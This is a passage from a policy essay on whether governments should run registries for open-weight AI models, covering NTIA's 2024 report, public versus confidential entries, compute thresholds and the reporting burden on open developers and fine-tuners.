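A campaigner against the release could quote the 20 points, and Cedar could quote the 6. The 6 points matter more when deciding whether to restrict Cedar's model, because a ban can't recall models people have already downloaded. But NTIA warned that one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another, and Tse and colleagues add that small increases can accumulate. Five more releases that each added 6 points would raise the success rate from 24% to 54%, though each might look acceptable by itself. A registry that kept older models' scores would show the total increase.

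If all developers ran a common test on their models, their registry entries could strengthen or weaken the case for a restriction. An open model that scored 55% when no earlier one had scored above 24% would be a strong candidate for delay, especially if defenders needed a few more months. If four open models from different countries already scored about 30%, holding back Cedar's would achieve very little. The registry wouldn't contain the search-engine result, so officials would have to commission that experiment. They would also need to consider the benefits of release, such as defenders using the model to find their own weaknesses.

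Researchers still disagree about how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the amount unclear. The Firefox experiment doesn't settle the question, because the best closed models had reached GLM-5.3's overall level of hacking skill six to seven months earlier. But the developer of a closed model can look for customers who are building attacks and cut them off.

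### The case for monitoring, and what followed

In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments, NTIA published the report commissioned by the Biden order. The agency concluded that there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

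Much of what NTIA proposed resembles a registry. It wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Any restriction has to come within that period. NTIA suggested audits of the most advanced closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, because their current abilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later.

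NTIA's report includes a sample decision table for weapons. One axis is how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and the other is how hard the materials are to buy. According to the table, if someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it would take a specialised doctorate, they should consider restricting only the materials. Registry entries could help officials estimate how much training a person would need, but not how hard the materials are to buy.

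The agency acknowledged that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks and that building the capacity would cost a lot. It also said that reporting could burden small companies and expose their secrets. Some of its evidence is now out of date. In 2024 it could state that no model gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did, but that may not be true of the models of late 2026.

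President Trump revoked the order six months after the report appeared. His administration's August 2026 testing framework covers only closed models, which fits NTIA's idea of using those models as an early warning. But the government hasn't published a measure of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and the best public figures are Epoch AI's.

Congress has faced pressure both to support open models and to restrict them. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging policymakers to avoid broad restrictions on open models (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). A September bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*). The Senate draft that Stan reported on that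 month would instead create a power to block models.

### Secret or public entries

McKernon and colleagues proposed letting the public check whether a developer had registered a particular model, but at first letting only approved officials see anything else. They feared that competitors would learn trade secrets from details such as a model's size, algorithms and training compute. Thieves or saboteurs could use the location of computers or the names of people with access to the weights. Test results might show criminals which model to misuse and how. Companies that could see one another's progress might also race to the next milestone and neglect safety. A private registry would also be quicker to set up, because developers would object less.

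The main objection to keeping a registry confidential is that outside researchers can't learn anything from data they can't see. Outsiders were able to catch changes to the main outcomes of drug trials only because anyone could read the trial registry. NTIA likewise wanted developers to test certain models before releasing the weights, and to make the results public as far as possible. The argument that openness would encourage racing is uncertain, since a company that can't see its rivals' progress may assume they are ahead and hurry anyway.

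Open developers have fewer secrets to protect than closed ones, because anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, and some open developers also publish the number of training tokens. But a detailed account of how testers got dangerous help from a model would be more harmful to publish if the model is open, because its developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

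A tiered registry would give different readers different parts of an entry. Five sample fields might work like this:

| Field | Public | Approved researchers | Officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name and licence terms | Everything, on release | Everything, on release | Names of models not yet released |
| Training compute | A range, such as 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 | Exact figure after six months | Exact figure at once |
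| Training data | Broad types | Number of tokens and main sources | Details of hazardous material |
| Safety tests | Which tests the developer planned and completed | Methods and scores | Prompts and techniques that produced dangerous help |
| Security of the weights | Whether an outsider has inspected it | Common weaknesses, without company names | Specific measures, and who has access |

The six-month delay assumes that information loses its commercial value by then. Open models are about four months behind, so a rival would gain little from a six-month-old compute figure. Those most worried about leaks would still object to the researchers' column, since each additional reader could leak the data. Those who want outside scrutiny might object that officials would choose the researchers and could leave out their critics. Nobody outside government could tell whether officials had read a worrying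 result in the "officials only" column and done nothing.

### What registration would cost open developers

In 2023 every open model was well below the federal reporting rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, as Narayanan and colleagues noted, so the rule would have placed no burden on open developers. Open models were probably still below that threshold in spring 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the first model of any kind to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It estimates that two leading open models from the following winter, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, used 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B used more, at about 4 × 10^25.

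In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought was the largest open model yet. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. *The Gap Closes Again* gives its training data as 33 trillion tokens, so the usual formula produces:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

That is a tenth of the American threshold and 3% below the European one. The formula's error for Llama 3.1 405B was about 6%, so V4-Pro could be on either side of the European threshold. A developer that wanted to avoid the EU's duties might well choose a run of this size, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek had that aim.

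Newer models have since overtaken it. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest among large open models. There are no reliable compute figures for either, so one of them may have passed 10^26.

A registry with the 10^26 threshold would therefore spare almost all open developers, but it would also contain almost nothing about open models. This gap is less serious because officials can download an open model and test it without asking anyone, though they would miss plans for future releases and details of the training data. Most of the uses described above rely instead on entries from closed developers, whose models show what open ones will soon be able to do.

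With a lower threshold, officials would learn more, but the burden on open developers would be greater. A few hundred hours of paperwork a year would be trivial for Meta but could be a serious burden for a university group. Some questions would also make no sense for open developers. McKernon and colleagues propose asking developers how they monitor a model after release. An open developer might have to answer that it can't see how people use its model, and officials should accept that answer.

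The people who modify open models could face the largest burden. By August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). If each version took an hour to register, the total would be 338,000 hours, nearly 70 times what federal officials expected their 2024 rule to require of the whole industry each year. A law could exempt anyone who used little compute, but that could also exempt people who remove a model's safeguards, which takes very little compute. Officials might do better to watch the websites that host modified models. Tse and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring for developers, though they admit that it can't reveal everything.

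The duty that McKernon and colleagues would place on customers could hurt openness more than the paperwork would. Chinese models are now the global default among open models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), and their developers may see no reason to register with the US government. Because of the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 would probably fall under the registry's rule for models with a demonstrated link to cyberattack. If Z.ai didn't register it, an American company that used it for defence, as Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, could face a fine. Legislators could avoid this by letting the customer or the government file a basic entry for a foreign model.

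AI Frontiers describes a "regulatory cliff", where a developer that grows slightly past a limit faces uncertain liability. The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how much changes when a developer crosses it. Many developers might weaken a model to avoid a lawsuit, but few would do so to avoid filling in a form. Narayanan and colleagues thought a reporting rule might encourage more efficient training, though they expected the savings on computing to be a much stronger motive.

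### What supporters of tighter limits would do with a registry

Some researchers think monitoring is too weak because nobody can undo an open release. In *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models hadn't happened, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They would let developers release a model openly only with credible evidence that they had dealt with its risks.

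They also complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Meta, for example, published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. With a registry, officials could require that assessment before release and compare it with other developers' assessments. The registry entry would need to include results from testers who had tried to remove the safeguards, since criminals will try to do the same.

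*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. A registry that recorded planned releases would give officials advance notice of when to act, which is why some open developers would fear it. The constitutional position is also unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

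AI Frontiers argues that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident evidence of a risk they can't reduce by less burdensome means. It wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages, which is hard to maintain after the hacking incidents of 2026. But it doesn't oppose disclosure, and if necessary it would have frontier developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with government testers and record why they decided to publish. Özcan and colleagues would want much the same documentation, but they would hold back the release until the developer had shown that the model was safe enough. AI Frontiers would allow it unless officials could show an unacceptable risk.

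Developers also have options between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Z.ai first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness while reducing the risk. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks show that the released model could still do serious damage. The staged release helped only if the partners used the time to strengthen their defences. A registry could record what they found and whether anyone fixed it before the weights came out.
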